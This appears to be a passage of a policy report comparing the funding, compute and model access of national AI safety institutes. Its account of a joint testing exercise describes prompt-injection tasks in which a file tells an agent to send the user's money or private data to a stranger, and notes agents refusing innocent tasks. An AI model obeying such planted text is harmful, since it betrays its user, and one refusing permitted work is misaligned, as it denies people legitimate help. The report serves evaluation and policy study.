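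There seems to be no published figure for how long approval takes. Founders and investors told Business Standard that Indian companies wait three to six months for processors they buy or reserve themselves (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026). Yet two weeks earlier a senior official had told the newspaper that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India, and the government was preparing to let the portal's providers sell capacity abroad. Both accounts could be true if companies want processors under their own control, or cannot get through the portal's checks quickly enough. Takshashila Institution researchers argued that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, and criticised the portal's fixed quotas.

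The official totals do not show how much capacity is idle. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 processors could supply those hours in ten days. But IndiaAI had allocated about ₹1,326 crore in subsidies by May, or more than ₹1,400 for each sanctioned hour, which is ten times the hourly price of an H100. The 9.3 million hours must therefore exclude some large grants, probably those for training India's own models.

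It is unconfirmed whether the safety institute or its partners have used the portal for evaluations. The August figures cover home-grown models, prototypes and deployed applications, with no mention of safety tests. IndiaAI's public register has columns for each applicant's name, organisation, processors and subsidy, so a single entry could show that they have. There will probably be enough capacity for evaluations. In the latest bidding round, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs in advance, and an institute that needed 16 of them would use 0.16 percent.

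### National compute in the other four countries

Britain has the opposite problem, too many applicants. Its AI Research Resource is a national service that runs on supercomputers including Isambard and Dawn. Startups can apply for up to a million GPU-hours each, according to Sovereign AI, a government programme that backs British AI companies. That would run the trillion-parameter example for seven years. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, which about 7,600 processors would take a full year to supply. Ministers promised the AI Security Institute priority access to the resource in 2023, so it should not have to join this queue, but the number of hours it uses does not appear to be public.

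The other three institutes have less certain access to their countries' computing power. Canada's 2024 AI package included C$2 billion for computing power, forty times the safety institute's share. The obvious source for Japan's institute is its partner AIST, which runs ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research. South Korea's institute could get compute through its parent, ETRI, or from the roughly 50,000 Nvidia processors that the government said in 2025 it would obtain for public use. It is unclear whether any of the three has a guaranteed share. For urgent tests, a guarantee matters more than the size of the national total, because sixteen processors available within a day are more useful than a thousand after a three-month application.

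### Free credits from the companies

Model credits are the closest equivalent to a GPU subsidy for closed models. The largest recent offer went to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says that OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, and that Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The government is adding £100 million. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash, so the lab cannot use it to pay scientists or rent a building.

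The sterling value also probably overstates what the gift costs the companies, because they can price credits at what customers pay rather than at what the models cost to run. The credits are worth their full price to the lab only if it would otherwise have bought that much use. If all £200 million were credits at OpenAI's prices, they would pay for about 1.6 million runs of the British cyber test. An evaluation institute would struggle to use models on that scale, though a laboratory searching for vaccines might well do so.

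Credits still have advantages. They let an institute do 200 runs instead of 20, and test ideas that may not work, without asking a finance ministry for more money. They can also come with engineers who know the model, as in Anthropic's offer. And a company that wants outsiders to find faults in its models has good reason to make testing cheap.

An institute may go easy on a company that pays part of its costs, or people may think it does. This can happen without any threat from the company, because the staff know that the credits will run out and that someone will have to ask for more. Credits also influence what work the institute does, since OpenAI's credits cannot pay for tests of a Chinese or French model. The Biosecurity Lab is less exposed to this than an evaluation institute would be, because its first tasks are to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments, and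 it does not have to publish assessments of its donors' products.

Nvidia's gift to Britain raises a milder version of the problem. The company promised $250 million of computing over five years to British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That is $50 million a year, or about £37 million, which is more than 60 percent of the AI Security Institute's planned yearly budget. Researchers can use the processors with any open-weight model, so the gift does not tie them to one developer's products. But Nvidia sells to most of the companies whose models they might study, and it would lose sales if safety findings slowed the industry.

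An evaluation institute can avoid most of the conflict by paying for the tests it publishes and using credits only for exploratory work. At $168 a run, 1,000 runs cost about £125,000, or 2.5 percent of a £5 million budget, so even a small institute can afford to turn down credits for its most important tests.

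## Judging whether a small institute has real or only symbolic capacity

An institute has only symbolic capacity if it exists and attends meetings but cannot produce test results of its own that anyone relies on. The argument that a small budget buys nothing better has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful testing of frontier models has a high minimum cost.
2. Most middle powers spend less than that.
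3. Below the minimum, an institute produces guidelines and attendance, not findings.
4. Its capacity is therefore symbolic.

Officials at Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) said in April 2026 that the country's AI evaluation institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself. It did not check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The officials blamed a shortage of staff and money, and called the institute's budget and staff overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes. They concluded that it had ended up only writing guides for companies.

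The same document casts some doubt on that explanation. The American institute had about as many staff as Japan's, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Money may explain part of the difference, but the American institute was also in the same country as the developers, an advantage that more funding could not give Japan's institute.

### What the minimum cost covers

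There seems to be no published figure for the minimum an institute needs to have real capacity, so nobody can say exactly which institutes fall below it. Britain's £60 million a year is a poor substitute because it pays for work in many fields. Each field has its own minimum, since a practice network doesn't help test for biological risks.

Building a test costs much more than running it, as the British cyber test showed. If a test as hard as that one took five evaluators five months to build, their time would cost about £370,000 at civil-service rates. Canada has at most about £2.5 million a year for in-house work, so it could afford to build one or two such tests and keep the people who understand them, but it could not do this for cyber security, chemistry, biology and safeguards together.

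Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, reduces the up-front work of testing models. A tester supplies the tasks, picks a model, gives it tools inside an isolated computer and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the attempts and logs each step. Writing this software from scratch could easily take a small team months. Researchers also share ready-made tests that run on Inspect, so a new institute can start by running those.

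Once a free test is public, however, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score then means little. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay on this problem that the Canadian institute wrote for the international network. The institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as biological or cyber datasets. A small institute can therefore get the software for free, but it has to build the most informative tests itself or persuade another institute to share them.

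### What the joint tests produced

The network lets small institutes do some testing together. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot on a single model in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as its leaders and Canada and South Korea among the other participants.

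The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Canada, Japan and South Korea were among the nine participants, but the United States was not. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyber attacks. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

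*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leak tests in detail. The teams assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so the agent's actions had no real effects.

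Singapore tested two models on the tasks, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, and had two other models judge whether each run was safe. People fluent in each language then judged the same runs without seeing the model judges' verdicts. According to the human judges, the closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23 percent. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates had been about 99 percent.

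The low scores overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The sample of 156 tasks was also small, so a score of 46 percent has a standard error of four points. Each model had only one run per language.

The comparison of human and automated judges is more useful to a small institute. One judging model's verdicts differed from the human judges' in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 percent. Both models were usually too lenient, and the disagreements were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated judging makes large tests cheap, but native speakers can catch errors in it that a richer institute without them would miss. Two models and 156 tasks give 312 runs to read in each language, which would take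 52 hours at ten minutes per run.

This is the best evidence that work on local languages needs expertise more than money. Two of the three worst cases were in Indian languages, but India did not take part. Speakers working with other countries' institutes judged the Hindi and Telugu runs.

It is harder to say what the exercise proves about each institute. Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, and most of the others translated tasks and judged results. South Korea's institute did more than most. It varied the closed model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also ran six open-weight models five times each. Larger models generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tests that the team could not explain. These are real findings, but Seah and colleagues did not name any of the models, so a minister could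 not use the results to decide whether a particular product was safe.

### Testing models without permission

The value of testing open-weight models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. In mid-2026, UK AISI measured this lag for two Chinese open-weight models by finding older closed models with similar scores and counting the months between release dates. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 4 months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly 7 months behind on simulated attacks on a whole network, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

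These figures cover only cyber skills, though UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts the general gap at a similar four to eight months. The British testers probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because they did not tune their setup for them. They warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

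Repeating the tests would cost little. The institute ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens a run. At the developers' own prices, a run of that length cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs of each would cost about $472. A small institute would still have to borrow the simulated network or build its own.

A government that tests an open-weight model after its release can learn what criminals will be able to do with it on their own computers, without a company watching. The test comes too late to stop the release, and nobody can recall the copies. But for a country whose banks and hospitals face the same attackers as everyone else's, this knowledge is arguably more urgent than early access to a closed model, whose developer can still monitor users and cut them off.

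### Whether access matters more than money

The developers of closed models, however, decide who may test them before release. On this view, a small institute needs permission more than money, and doubling its budget would change little.

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to new models after cybersecurity reviews by the US government, according to *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* (Japan Herald). In September, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them. The explanation quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says the White House wanted to make sure that US systems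 were secure before partners got the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the institute would keep its early access and that it had Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon, as Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reported. The institute, the best funded outside the two AI superpowers, had nearly lost its main advantage for reasons unrelated to its budget.

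Money and access are connected. A developer has more reason to admit testers who can find faults its own staff missed, and Britain spent years and a great deal of money becoming good at this. Microsoft's president called Britain the best in the world at such testing the same weekend the restrictions ended. An institute also needs staff to make use of access. If a developer hands over a model a week before release, an institute with no spare evaluators and no test ready will learn almost nothing from it.

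Japan may soon provide a better test of the two explanations. Its institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. The main terms listed by the Cabinet Office cover shared methods, joint tools and exchanges of views, with no mention of unreleased models. The government has since provided far more money, and its road map calls for a test environment first, then evaluations for risks such as chemical and biological weapons by fiscal 2028. If the institute has the staff and equipment by then but still has no early access to models, the shortage of money was not the main problem.

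For Canada, an extra C$10 million a year would probably pay for a second field of testing, more private tests and secure rooms for unreleased models, but it would not oblige any company to supply those models. Japan is also trying a cheaper kind of access. It plans to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US*. A state can use a warning about a flaw in its hospitals' software, for example, without testing the model that found the flaw.

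### Five tests of real capacity

A reader who has to judge an institute can look for five things in its record:

- **Published results on named frontier models.** Outsiders can check these, and they show that the institute can finish a test.
- **Pre-release access.** It suggests that a developer trusts the institute's security and expects something useful back.
- **A finding the developer lacked.** This is the best evidence of skill, but companies and institutes may keep it secret.
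- **A repeat of another institute's result.** Repeating a test is cheap and shows whether the staff can detect a mistake.
- **A decision that changed.** A delayed release, a repaired safeguard or a cancelled government purchase would count.

Britain clearly passes the first two. It very likely passes the third as well, since it has got past every system's protections. Even in Britain, though, outsiders can rarely trace a decision to one test result. The other four institutes have much thinner records.

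| Test | Canada | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on named frontier models | None apparent | None apparent; could not evaluate models itself in April 2026 | None apparent; has tested unnamed models | None apparent |
| Pre-release access | None announced | Agreement with Anthropic, early access not mentioned | None announced | None announced |
| Finding the developer lacked | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
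| Repeat of another's result | Joint exercises, own share unclear | Checked Singapore's judgements in English | Checked the same judgements and ran its own variations | Not in the network |
| Changed decision | Unknown | Helped draft guidelines for companies, without test results of its own | Unknown | Unknown |

By these tests, Japan's institute had mostly symbolic testing capacity in April 2026, as its government more or less admitted. South Korea's institute has the best public evidence of hands-on work among the four, but it publishes no budget, which makes it hard to rank the institutes by spending. Canada's record is too thin to judge, partly because its larger funding stream pays university scientists who publish under their own names.

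There is almost nothing to assess for India. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued for an Indian institute in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, hoping it would provide expertise and keep India involved in international talks on AI safety. Taking part in those talks was thus one of its purposes, and by that measure India's absence from the network matters as much as its lack of published tests.

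An institute can fail all five tests and still be useful. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests. An evaluator who knows the joint exercises would ask whether a person or a model judged the refusals, in which language, and over how many runs. A ministry without such an evaluator has to take the number on trust. Two or three good evaluators are enough to do this work, but only if ministers consult them before signing a contract.

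### Specialising, pooling and paying into another programme

A government that cannot afford a full institute can specialise. Languages are the obvious choice for Japan, South Korea and India, and a country with a large banking or shipping industry could test agents in that setting. An essay by France's institute recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it, then running a light test and going deeper only if that finds something. A specialist institute will miss dangers outside its field, so it needs a partner willing to warn it about them.

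A small institute doesn't have to write every test itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes between tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by outsiders with grants, and by AI companies. A small institute could reserve its staff for work that involves state secrets or needs an answer within days, and give grants for the rest.

Pooling money would achieve more. Four countries that each contributed £2.5 million would have £10 million a year, enough for about 28 evaluators if they spent half of it on staff at civil-service rates. They could share the cost of one private test instead of each building a similar one. CSIS recommended avoiding such duplicate research, but warned that collaboration takes up staff time and possibly money.

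The members of a pool would have to agree on which models to test first and who may see dangerous results. Getting early access would be even harder, because the White House hesitated to let one close ally see unreleased models and would probably be more reluctant with four governments. A pool is therefore better suited to testing open-weight models and building shared tests than to testing models before release.

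The cheapest option is to pay into another country's programme. Canada put C$1 million (between £520,000 and £600,000) into Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human values. This contribution is about 4 percent of the fund, so Canada supports much more research than it could pay for alone. But the same money would have employed three evaluators in Ottawa for a year, ready for urgent tests.
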